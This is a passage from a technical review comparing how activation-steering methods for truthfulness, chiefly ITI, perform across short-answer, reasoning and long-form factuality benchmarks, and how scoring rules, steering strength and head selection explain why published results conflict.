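ITI raised the multiple-choice score on Natural Questions by 4.7 points in Li and colleagues' test, but in *TruthFlow* it lowered the share of generated answers that were true by 8.6 points. The two studies used the same 3,610 questions and false answers but differed in almost everything else.

| | Li and colleagues | *TruthFlow* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaMA-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
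| Instruction tuning | no | yes |
| ITI strength | alpha = 15 on 48 heads | not listed |
| Task | rank two given answers | write an answer |
| Success | true answer is more probable | GPT-4 accepts the answer |
| Unsteered score | 46.6% | 57.8% |
| With ITI | 51.3% | 49.2% |

Other studies make some of these explanations less likely. Instruction tuning alone does not seem to reverse the result, because Cheng and colleagues found that ITI improved the multiple-choice score on Natural Questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The newer model isn't a sufficient explanation either, because Liao and colleagues trained their steering on TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gained 5.2 points on Natural Questions by multiple choice. With the same model, TruthFlow gained 0.2 points on Natural Questions when the model had to write its answers. Both methods adapt the vector to each question but differ in other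 ways, so the comparison at best suggests that the form of the test is the main cause. The strength of ITI could matter just as much.

It is easy to see how the same steering could raise one score and lower the other. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to possible answers to two questions:

| Question | Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct answer | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A | GPT-4's false answer | 0.05 | 0.03 |
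| A | "I have no comment" | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| B | correct answer | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | GPT-4's false answer | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| B | a different wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Before steering, the model passes the multiple-choice test on question A and fails it on B. After steering, it passes on both, because the correct answer to B now scores higher than GPT-4's false one. When the model instead writes its most probable answer, it gets A right and B wrong before steering, but afterwards it declines to answer A and still gets B wrong. Steering has raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50% to 100% and lowered the share of correct written answers from 50% to zero.

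The two published results differ in both model and scoring, so they don't separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. Researchers could separate these effects by running ITI on both models, LLaMA-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scoring each model both ways. The prompt, heads, directions and strength would have to stay the same for both kinds of score.

Steering strength is harder to equalize between models, since an alpha of 15 may disturb one model far more than another. Researchers could choose strengths that increase each model's loss on ordinary text by the same amount, or report results for a range of strengths. The test should also include random steering directions and a TruthfulQA run as controls. Graders should not know which answers come from a steered model, and they should count correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers separately.

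### Directions fitted on the target dataset

ITI may do badly on trivia because its vector came from TruthfulQA, or because a constant vector barely improves trivia answers, whatever data it comes from. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on the second possibility in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*. They fitted separate ITI directions for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the science dataset SciQ, using 1,000 questions for each, and for TruthfulQA, using 408. Five models wrote the answers.

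LITO generates five answers to each question, using ITI at strengths of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A small recurrent network then uses the model's activations to predict which answers are accurate. LITO returns the answer with the highest model confidence among those predicted to be accurate, or "I have no comment" if there are none. The idea came from seeing Llama-2-7B-Chat answer different Natural Questions items correctly at different strengths, though no strength gave the right answer to "What flag is red and has a gold star?"

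The study uses a score called TA, the geometric mean of accuracy and truthfulness, where truthfulness includes refusals:

$$\text{TA} = \sqrt{\text{accuracy} \times (\text{accuracy} + \text{refusals})}$$

This score can rise when a model gives fewer correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right, for a TA of 30%. It then replaces 40 of its answers with "I have no comment", including 5 that were right. Accuracy falls to 25%, but truthfulness rises to 65% and TA to 40%. Under the grading in *TruthFlow*, where GPT-4 counts refusals as both incorrect and uninformative, True\*Info would fall from 30% to 15%, so the same change could look like an improvement in one study and a large decline in the other.

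The next table gives TA for the three larger models. Each cell shows the scores without steering, with ITI and with LITO. For ITI, the researchers picked the best of the five strengths after seeing the results.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 / 31.7 / 38.8 | 32.7 / 33.9 / 41.5 | 30.0 / 30.3 / 36.2 |
| SciQ | 65.4 / 66.1 / 66.2 | 71.4 / 72.1 / 71.6 | 61.7 / 61.4 / 61.9 |
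| TriviaQA | 70.0 / 70.7 / 74.0 | 76.1 / 76.2 / 76.6 | 67.7 / 68.3 / 72.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 / 49.9 / 49.6 | 52.4 / 52.8 / 54.3 | 43.1 / 41.5 / 45.0 |

On the three datasets other than TruthfulQA, ITI gained an average of only 0.7 points on these models, even though its directions came from the same dataset it was tested on, its strength was the best of five, and the score rewards refusals. Picking the best of five noisy results could alone account for much of that gain. ITI did much better on the two GPT-2 models that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also tested, raising TA on TriviaQA by 18 points for one and 10 for the other. Those models are much weaker, and refusals may explain a large part of the increase.

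Since directions fitted on trivia questions hardly improved written answers to trivia questions, directions fitted on TruthfulQA are unlikely to do better. However, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues steered along the probe's weights, and the stronger mean-difference version of ITI may allow somewhat larger gains. Directions extracted with Zou and colleagues' method did no better on Llama-2-7B-Chat, though. Even at the best strength, they gained 0.2 points on Natural Questions, 0.7 on SciQ and 0.6 on TriviaQA.

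LITO's gains on Natural Questions are much larger, at 6 to 10 points, but they don't show that the steering found better answers. A simpler rule achieved 45% to 81% of the same gain by taking the most confident of the five steered answers and declining to answer if its confidence was below 0.6. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO trades some accuracy for truthfulness.

The scores in the table don't measure transfer, because each dataset had its own directions. In a separate experiment, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained LITO on each dataset and tested it on the others. They report limited transfer from TruthfulQA, but LITO trained on TriviaQA scored nearly as well as when it was trained on the target dataset. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in their multiple-choice tests.

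TruthfulQA's smaller training set and longer answers, as well as its subject matter, may explain its poor results. LITO trained on 408 TruthfulQA questions, compared with about 4,000 from each of the other datasets. The training answers were full sentences for TruthfulQA, but names and short phrases for the other datasets. A fairer comparison would use 408 training questions from every dataset and ask for answers of the same length.

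*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives another reason to expect a loss. It reports that some truth directions in models work across many domains while others are specific to one, and that the specific ones steer more effectively. A refitted vector would then have an advantage over a frozen one even if both were fitted on the same amount of data.

### Multi-step facts and family relations

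*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for ITI on written answers. To choose which attention heads to steer, they train a small autoencoder on each head's activations, instead of a linear probe, and rank the heads by how well its codes separate true answers from false ones. To test transfer, they chose heads on TruthfulQA and used them to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on MQuAKE, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, and CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related.

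The answers were scored by exact match, which requires the model's answer to be the same as the reference. The table also includes LoFiT, which learns its steering vectors by fine-tuning.

| Method | MQuAKE, 864 questions (%) | CLUTRR, 450 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.95 | 38.00 |
| ITI | 30.40 | 47.00 |
| ITI with REAL's heads | 36.40 | 51.33 |
| LoFiT | 40.52 | 59.78 |
| LoFiT with REAL's heads | 42.20 | 63.00 |

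Ordinary ITI gained about nine points on both datasets. If the scores are treated as independent, the gain is 4.5 standard errors on MQuAKE and 2.7 on CLUTRR, so neither is likely to be due to chance. REAL's choice of heads added another six points on MQuAKE and four on CLUTRR, though the CLUTRR difference could be noise because it is based on only 450 questions.

Zhan and colleagues state that they kept the heads from TruthfulQA, but they don't say where the vectors and the steering strength came from. They call the test zero-shot and list no training examples for MQuAKE or CLUTRR, which suggests that the vectors also came from TruthfulQA. If so, this is the strongest evidence that a frozen truth vector can improve written answers on another benchmark. If they instead computed new vectors from MQuAKE and CLUTRR examples, the result shows only that the choice of heads transfers.

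Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer in the wrong form, so a chat model that writes "Anna is Tom's sister" may fail where "sister" would pass. The unsteered scores could be low partly for this reason, and steering could raise them simply by making answers shorter. An example that Zhan and colleagues give from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hints at this. Asked what color the sun is when viewed from space, the unsteered model repeats "when viewed from space" in its answer, while the model with ITI writes only "The sun appears white." One example is weak evidence, but this explanation would be easy to check by accepting any answer that contains the reference.

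Shorter answers might also explain some of the disagreement with *TruthFlow*. The examples used to teach GPT-4 to judge informativeness in that paper include two very short replies, "No." and "notre dame", both marked uninformative. A vector that shortens a model's answers could therefore raise its exact-match score but lower its True\*Info.

The tasks also differ. In CLUTRR, the story contains the information the model needs, so it tests reasoning from a text rather than recall. MQuAKE requires recall, but the model also has to link the facts correctly. Steering might help with those steps without helping the model answer a question like "Who wrote this song?" Researchers could test this by running the same steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions and TriviaQA with the same scoring rule.

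### Newer question sets

No published study appears to have tested a frozen TruthfulQA vector on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, or on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying popularity. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) comes close. It uses 4,000 PopQA questions, 1,000 from each quarter of the popularity range, but it measures truthfulness steering by multiple choice on 409 held-out TruthfulQA questions.

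SimpleQA would be useful because its graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. With those three numbers, readers could tell whether ITI makes a model give more wrong answers or just attempt fewer questions. The *TruthFlow* totals don't separate these two outcomes.

PopQA could test the idea that steering helps only when a model already gives the right answer some probability. Models tend to have learned the facts about very popular subjects but not about obscure ones. If the idea is right, steering should change little at either end of the popularity range and help most in the middle. If steering mainly makes models more cautious, non-answers should rise steadily as subjects become more obscure.

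## Evidence from biographies and other long answers

A short answer is usually right or wrong as a whole, but a biography can give the right birthplace and the wrong career. Biographies can also differ in which facts they include, so steering can change what they omit as well as what they get right.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

The usual score for biographies is FActScore, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) use in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. In their version, GPT-3.5 splits the text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". A smaller model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, then compares each claim with Wikipedia, and the score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Checking by hand is slow, taking professional fact-checkers about nine minutes per biography.

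LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics and asks for longer answers. Its original checker looks up each claim with Google Search, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) also uses Google Search to collect evidence. *IUQ* (2026) instead uses 50 prompts whose subjects have Wikipedia entries and checks claims against those entries, so that the results are easier to reproduce. Two LongFact scores may therefore come from different checkers.

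The share of correct claims is called precision, and it ignores how much the model wrote. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, therefore list two more numbers beside FActScore: the number of claims per answer and the share of prompts that the model answers at all. Studies using LongFact usually report recall, which compares the number of correct claims with a target $K$, and F1, which combines recall with precision. For an answer with $c$ correct and $w$ wrong claims,

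$$P = \frac{c}{c+w}, \qquad R_K = \frac{c}{K}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

Suppose an unsteered model writes a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them correct. With steering, it makes only eight of the same claims, seven of them correct. With a target of 20 claims, the scores are:

| | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 12 | 8 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
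| Steered | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 35% | 50% |

Precision rises by 27.5 points, although the model hasn't corrected any errors. Some readers would prefer the second biography, but they might get something similar by asking the unsteered model to be more selective. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains a model to do this, with the prompt specifying the desired level of accuracy. A good control for a steering experiment would be an unsteered model that makes the same number of claims.

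### Directions fitted on biographies

To compare ITI with fine-tuning, Tian and colleagues tested both on biographies of 59 well-known people and questions about 50 medical conditions. They extracted claims from the training texts for each task, labelled them with FActScore, and steered from the incorrect claims towards the correct ones, rather than taking ITI's directions from TruthfulQA. The experiment therefore tests whether ITI works on long answers when it has data from the same task.

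The baseline in the next table is a 7B model that Tian and colleagues had fine-tuned on example answers. They applied either ITI or DoLa to this baseline. DoLa is a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers. "Factuality tuning" is their own method, which trains the model to prefer answers with higher FActScores. The counts are averages per answer.

| Model | Method | Biographies: correct | wrong | precision | Medical: correct | wrong | precision |
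|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | baseline | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8% | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0% |
| | ITI | 11.67 | 6.69 | 66.9% | 8.91 | 5.16 | 63.3% |
| | DoLa | 11.75 | 3.84 | 75.4% | 8.03 | 5.91 | 57.6% |
| | factuality tuning | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2% | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | baseline | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| | ITI | 18.50 | 5.75 | 76.0% | 10.97 | 4.06 | 73.0% |
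| | DoLa | 13.41 | 5.84 | 69.6% | 9.72 | 4.38 | 69.0% |
| | factuality tuning | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |

ITI clearly raised precision in three of the four comparisons, but in different ways. In LLaMA-7B's biographies, it removed 5.5 wrong claims and 2.1 correct ones per answer. In Llama-2's biographies, it added 6.3 correct claims and only 0.6 wrong ones, so leaving out doubtful claims cannot explain the gain. The exception was LLaMA-7B's medical answers, where ITI reduced correct claims by 17% and wrong claims by 18%, making the answers shorter but not more accurate.

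These gains are much larger than the average gain of 0.7 points that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found when they fitted and tested ITI on the same short-answer datasets. This may be because long answers let a model choose what to mention. If a model lacks the answer to a short question, such as who wrote a song, it can only guess or decline, but in a biography it can move on to facts it is more likely to get right.

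The labels used to fit ITI and the final scores both came from FActScore, so ITI may have learned some of FActScore's biases as well as the difference between true and false claims. When Tian and colleagues had people check the fact-tuned LLaMA-7B against its baseline, the share of claims judged correct in the biographies also rose sharply, from 58.2% to 84.6%. They did not have people check ITI.

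### A direction frozen from TruthfulQA

Direct tests of TruthfulQA directions on long answers are rare. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report one in an appendix to *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*. They had no labelled true and false examples for LongFact, so they reused the interventions they had fitted on TruthfulQA for ITI and for their own method, RADIANT. RADIANT edits attention heads in a single layer, and only when classifiers predict that the text is becoming untruthful.

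The evaluation uses the code and set-up from *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024). Models respond to 120 prompts with detailed descriptions, often more than 1,000 tokens long. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits the descriptions into claims, and GPT-4 judges each one. The recall target is 128 correct claims.

| Model | Steering | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | none | 87.54 | 55.42 | 69.02 |
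| | ITI | 88.01 | 56.73 | 68.50 |
| | RADIANT | 88.52 | 56.17 | 70.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | none | 88.18 | 59.23 | 72.15 |
| | ITI | 87.82 | 58.73 | 72.20 |
| | RADIANT | 89.03 | 59.22 | 73.73 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ITI "transfers well" to Qwen2 but does poorly on Mistral. The differences are too small to support either conclusion. ITI raised Qwen2's precision by 0.5 points and lowered Mistral's by 0.4. Recall rose from about 71 to 73 correct claims per answer for Qwen2 and fell from 76 to 75 for Mistral. Even if every claim were an independent observation, the standard error of the change in precision would be nearly 0.5 points. It is probably larger, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. RADIANT's gains of 1.0 and 0.9 points are more promising but still small.

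The F1 column is unreliable. With ITI, Qwen2's precision and recall both rose while its F1 fell, and the opposite happened with Mistral. Averaging over answers can produce such reversals, but an average of F1 scores cannot exceed the F1 computed from average precision and average recall over the same answers. Five of the six reported F1 scores exceed this limit. For unsteered Qwen2, the limit is 67.9 and the reported score is 69.0. Unless the F1 averages leave out some answers, the precision, recall and F1 columns are inconsistent.

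On Mistral, ITI lowered both the true share and True\*Info on TruthfulQA itself, so the LongFact result for Mistral is weak evidence about transfer. Qwen2 is a better test, although the table of its TruthfulQA results gives True\*Info scores higher than the true shares, which is impossible. The two column headings are probably swapped. If so, ITI raised Qwen2's true share on TruthfulQA from 64.1% to 73.7% but lowered its informative share from about 79% to 68%. On LongFact, the gain was only half a point, and there was no loss of informativeness.

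The steering strength could explain the small effect. Nguyen and colleagues say that their ITI settings follow Li and colleagues' paper and code, and those settings may not suit newer models. Testing several strengths would show whether a larger improvement is possible.

The same appendix includes a transfer test on short answers with LLaMA-7B. ITI raised the share judged true from 18.5% to 18.9% on Natural Questions and from 92.3% to 94.2% on TriviaQA, whereas in *TruthFlow* it caused clear losses with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The TriviaQA scores look too high for written answers from such an old model, so the judging may have been too lenient. Still, the result is another reason not to assume that ITI harms short answers in every model.

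### Precision gained by saying less

*Integrative Decoding* compares several methods other than truth vectors on TruthfulQA, biographies and LongFact, using the same six models. In the biography task, models list five achievements of a computer scientist, so their answers can't vary much in length. In the paper's own method, the model writes several answers, then generates a new one token by token, combining the predictions it makes after seeing each earlier answer. Five of the other methods also start from several answers, including self-reflection, which prompts the model to extract the factual information from them, and fine-grained self-consistency, which prompts it to keep what they have in common.

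The changes for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percentage points, were:

| Method | TruthfulQA, true | Biographies, precision | LongFact, precision | LongFact, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Self-reflection | +4.4 | +7.4 | −0.6 | −24.6 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | +3.1 | +1.3 | +2.5 | −23.4 |
| Integrative decoding | +10.0 | +15.4 | +2.2 | +7.0 |

Fine-grained self-consistency is a real example of the pattern in the hypothetical biography above. It raised precision on LongFact from 90.0% to 92.5%, but reduced the number of correct claims per answer from about 90 to about 61. On TruthfulQA, the method appeared to help modestly. Integrative decoding needs many times more computation than ordinary decoding, but it improved all four scores, so one method can help with both short and long answers.

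DoLa barely changed the scores of any of the six models. The changes ranged from −1.2 to +0.7 points in the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, from −1.3 to +0.5 on biographies, and from −0.8 to +0.6 in F1 on LongFact. Because DoLa gained so little on TruthfulQA, the experiment can't show whether its gains carry over to long answers.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, found larger changes in biographies. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's FActScore from 30.7% to 33.9%, mainly by removing about three wrong claims per answer. Tian and colleagues report a much larger gain of 19 points for DoLa on their fine-tuned version of the same model. With Llama-2-7B, DoLa lowered the score from 40.5% to 39.0% and the share of prompts answered from 99% to 72%. Zhang and colleagues quote ITI's published TruthfulQA scores but give no biography results for it.

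### Strength and length

Stronger steering eventually makes text worse. Nguyen and colleagues measured this for RADIANT, though only on TruthfulQA's short questions. For LLaMA-7B, the results at different strengths were:

| Strength | True (%) | Informative (%) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 22.2 | 95.5 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 92.0 | 2.14 |
| 10 | 36.1 | 91.5 | 2.17 |
| 15 | 44.5 | 90.8 | 2.19 |
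| 20 | 43.5 | 84.2 | 2.29 |

Up to 15, the model becomes much more truthful and only slightly less informative. At 20 it is no more truthful than at 15, and Nguyen and colleagues report more unnatural sentences. A comparable curve for long answers would also need to show the number of claims, because TruthfulQA's informativeness measure only records whether the model gave a real answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Qwen2 on a creative-writing benchmark, where ITI lowered its Elo rating from 592.5 to 554.6 and RADIANT lowered it to 578.6. On the usual Elo scale, the model steered with ITI would win about 45% of comparisons with the unsteered one, a moderate loss that a factuality score would not have shown. They think that steering for truthfulness may restrict the choice of words.

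Steering might be riskier in longer answers. ITI adds the same shift at every token, and each new token depends on text that steering has already altered. Suppose steering independently spoiled one token in a thousand. A 15-token answer would have no spoiled tokens 98.5% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time. One spoiled token could lead the model to write a paragraph of false details. Steering could also help more in longer answers, since a correct opening sentence may help the model stay accurate later.

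None of the steering experiments above tests this hypothesis. On LongFact, ITI changed precision by less than half a point in answers with around 80 claims, so there is no sign of severe accumulating damage. But an average over whole answers could hide a gain in the early paragraphs and a loss in the later ones.

Another possibility is that a direction learned from TruthfulQA's short answers fits long ones poorly. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) offers indirect evidence, because it tested probes that detect errors but don't steer the model. The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random error above a random correct item. On LongFact, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, however much short-answer data they had. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored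 less than 0.05 below probes trained on short ones. Li and colleagues found that a probe that detects errors well may still give a poor steering direction, so this doesn't establish that a vector fitted on long answers would steer better.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by fitting one vector on TruthfulQA and another on claims from long answers, then testing both at several answer lengths. The length test could follow *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which requests descriptions of 183 people and 140 other subjects and varies only the requested length. If damage from the shift accumulates, both vectors should do worse as answers grow, and accuracy should fall faster towards the end of a steered answer than an unsteered one. If the TruthfulQA vector simply fits long answers poorly, the vector from long answers should stay more accurate. Switching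 steering off after the first few sentences would also show whether later errors come from the continuing shift or from the text already produced under it.

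## Repeating the method on other model families

A truth vector refitted to a new model must improve TruthfulQA answers before any benefit can transfer to trivia or biographies. In the original paper, ITI raised True\*Info by 13 points on LLaMA-7B and by nearly 33 on Alpaca. Other groups have had much less success on newer models.

### ITI on six newer chat models

*TruthFlow* includes ITI as a baseline on six chat models. The researchers used 408 TruthfulQA questions for fitting and the other 409 for testing. They used the same concise prompt and GPT-4 grading as in their transfer tests.

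| Model | True\*Info, no steering | True\*Info, ITI | Change | Change in MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.56 | 43.11 | −1.45 | −1.22 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 52.79 | 47.43 | −5.36 | −0.98 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 47.97 | 49.32 | +1.35 | +2.69 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 74.39 | 71.07 | −3.32 | −0.73 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69.99 | 64.34 | −5.65 | −3.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 58.33 | 61.46 | +3.13 | +1.22 |

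With 409 questions, True\*Info scores in this range have a standard error of roughly 2 to 2.5 points. Each change is the difference between two scores, so its standard error would be 3 to 3.5 points if the two scores were independent. Only the losses on Llama-2-13B and Mistral v0.3 are clearly larger than that, and neither reaches two standard errors. The loss on the other Mistral model and the gain on Gemma are larger than the standard error of a single score, but not clearly larger than that of a difference.

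Comparing the grades question by question, with and without ITI, might make the losses more convincing. On Llama-2-13B, the number of true answers fell by 19. That drop would be at least two standard errors if ITI changed the grade on no more than about 90 of the 409 questions, but the paper doesn't report how many grades changed.

The table therefore doesn't prove that ITI harms any one of these models, but it is good evidence against gains as large as the original ones. A 13-point gain would be about four standard errors, and the largest gain here is 3.1 points. The test could also detect improvements, since TruthFlow's own method gained 13 points on Llama-3 and 15 on Gemma.

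NL-ITI, a variant that uses a small neural network instead of a linear probe to choose the heads, did no better in the same comparison. It gained less than two points on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3 and lost between three and nine on the other four models. Nguyen and colleagues also found that ITI lowered True\*Info on Mistral v0.2.

### ITI on Llama and Qwen

Zhan and colleagues ran ordinary ITI as a baseline for REAL, their method of choosing heads with an autoencoder. They list eight models, and their main TruthfulQA table covers seven of them, leaving out Vicuna-7B. The MC1 scores, ordered by how well each model did without steering, were:

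| Model | No steering | ITI | ITI with REAL's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

ITI helped the three weakest models and made little difference to the next two, but it lowered the scores of the two Qwen models by 9 and 16 points, which is far too much to be noise. A question has about four false answers, so random guessing would score a little over 20%. With steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored not far above that.

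ITI's effect on written answers also differed by model. It raised the share that gpt-5-mini judged true from 33.3% to 54.6% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and lowered it from 76.1% to 57.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Part of Qwen's loss seems to come from reduced caution. In older LLaMA models, stronger steering makes "I have no comment" more common, but in several of the Qwen answers that Zhan and colleagues print, steering has the opposite effect. For example, when asked what happened to Paul McCartney on November 9, 1966, the date a conspiracy theory gives for his death, the unsteered model replies "I have no comment", which counts as true. With ITI, it invents a car accident in which McCartney broke his legs. Reduced caution can't be the whole explanation, though, because the multiple-choice scores also fell.

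The abstract reports that REAL improves on ITI by 20% on average and by up to 81.5%. The 81.5% is the relative gain in MC1 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI's score had collapsed. REAL's improvement over the unsteered model is about 10%.

ITI also needed more data in these tests than in Li and colleagues' original work, where 5% of the questions was enough for LLaMA-7B. When Zhan and colleagues halved the training set, ITI's MC1 score fell from 36.7% to 28.3% on Llama-3.1 and from 30.7% to 27.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. The two results use different scores, but they may mean that the average difference between true and false answers is a noisier guide in newer models.

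### Three results for one model

Llama-2-7B-Chat appears in three of these studies, and they disagree about whether ITI works on it.

| Source | True answers, no steering | True answers, ITI | MC1, no steering | MC1, ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthX* | 36.96 | 41.74 | 34.64 | 34.64 |
| *TruthFlow* | 49.39 | 48.17 | 32.03 | 30.81 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 33.27 | 54.59 | 28.52 | 32.80 |

Each study used a different judge for written answers, which could explain some of the spread. But MC1 involves no judge, and the effect on MC1 still ranges from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 4.3. The unsteered scores differ by 6 points, so the groups must also have used different prompts, test questions or software.

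The groups also applied the vector differently. Kenneth Li, first author of the ITI paper, keeps the method's code in a public repository, likenneth's *honest_llama*. In July 2023 Li added likenneth's *honest_llama2_chat_7B*, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with the steering built into its weights, and wrote on its page that a lack of GPU memory ruled out larger models. Li's model is probably the published model used in the *TruthX* tests.

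In August 2024, after the release of LLaMA-3, Justin Ji replicated ITI on a range of LLaMA models. Ji added the LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 results to the repository and published a set of edited models. One of them, jujipotle's *honest_llama_7B*, uses the original settings of 48 heads and a strength of 15.

Ji warns that a model with built-in steering differs slightly from ITI as the paper describes it. The built-in version stores the vector in the attention layers' bias terms, so it shifts every token the model processes, including the instructions and the question. The original method starts steering only after the prompt, and Ji suggests switching the biases on at that point to match it more closely.

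The difference could be large when the prompt is long. If the instructions and sample questions take up 150 tokens and the answer 15, the original method shifts the activations at about 15 positions, and the built-in version shifts them at 165. Because the model attends to the prompt as it generates the answer, the shifted prompt activations also affect the answer. Two studies could therefore apply quite different amounts of steering even if they use the same vector at the same strength.

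In January 2024 the developer of pyvene, a library for editing activations, extracted the bias terms from Li's Llama-2 model and released them as a separate file. When loaded through pyvene, they act on each token the model generates but not on the prompt. Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the prompt tokens by running both versions on the same questions. The repository's maintainers switched to pyvene in September 2024 but recommend the older scripts for reproducing the original paper.

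### Why the gain might disappear

**Stronger baselines.** Newer models give better answers to begin with, which leaves less to gain. This may limit the results on the two Mistral models, where TruthFlow's own method added only 2 to 5 points. It doesn't explain why ITI slightly lowered True\*Info on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the same study, because TruthFlow raised that model's score from 44.6% to 54.9%, which shows there was room to improve. A strong baseline also can't explain a loss without a further assumption, for example that a good model already does most of what the vector encourages, so adding the vector mainly disrupts it.

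Instruction tuning is a less likely cause. Alpaca was instruction-tuned and had the largest gain in the original paper. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B gained similar amounts (6.0 and 4.3 points), and the base version of Qwen2.5 lost 9 points. However, companies now train chat models much more extensively than Alpaca was trained, so Alpaca is only a partial counterexample.

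Zhan and colleagues suggest that shared key-value heads explain the failures on Qwen and Llama-3.1. An attention head uses stored keys and values to look up information from earlier tokens. In older models, each head has its own set, but many newer ones use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a set to save memory.

The results in *TruthFlow* don't fit this explanation well. ITI improved only Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2, which each use shared key-value heads, and one of the two largest losses was in Llama-2-13B, which doesn't. The mechanism is also unclear, because ITI shifts the output of individual heads, and each head in a group still produces its own output. Sharing might still affect which heads the probes select. If heads in the same group produce similar outputs, the probes could pick several near-duplicates, which would concentrate the shifts in fewer places.

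**The choice of heads** has better support. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the 48 heads that REAL selected hardly overlap with the 48 that ITI selected. When Zhan and colleagues steered REAL's heads along the same kind of mean-difference direction, MC1 rose by 4 points on that model and by 6 on the base version. In both models, groups of attention heads share key-value heads, so this sharing doesn't prevent steering from working. REAL also pushes the more relevant heads harder, but switching this off on Llama-2-7B-Chat changed the score by only 0.1 points with 48 heads. NL-ITI also replaces the linear probe with something more flexible, and its poor results are a reason for caution.

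**Strength** could matter just as much. Zhan and colleagues tried ITI at seven strengths on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Compared with the unsteered score of 28.52, MC1 changed by the following number of percentage points:

| Strength | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in MC1 | +2.0 | +6.0 | +6.6 | +3.6 | −2.4 | −5.0 | −6.6 |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 20 turns a gain of 6.6 points into a loss of 2.4. A model that tolerates only half as much steering as this one would therefore do badly at the standard strength of 15, even if weaker steering would help it. Zhan and colleagues don't report results across a range of strengths for Qwen, so its collapse could be due to excessive steering. The number of heads also matters, because steering 48 of them alters a larger share of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784, than of LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024.

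Li and colleagues describe the strength as a setting that the user tunes to balance truthfulness against helpfulness. On this view, a re-run that copies the value for LLaMA-7B isn't a fair test of ITI, and the sweep above supports them. The comparison in *TruthFlow* may have been unfair to ITI for the same reason. *TruthFlow* lists a separate layer and strength for its own method on each of the six models, with strengths from 1.5 to 4.3, but no settings for ITI.

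Tuning the strength doesn't always make ITI work, though. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested five strengths on TruthfulQA, and even the best gained only 0.4 points on Llama-2-13B-Chat and lost 1.6 on Vicuna-7B. However, they used the weaker probe-weight direction. ITI has failed most consistently on Llama-2-13B-Chat, with no worthwhile gain in any of three studies.

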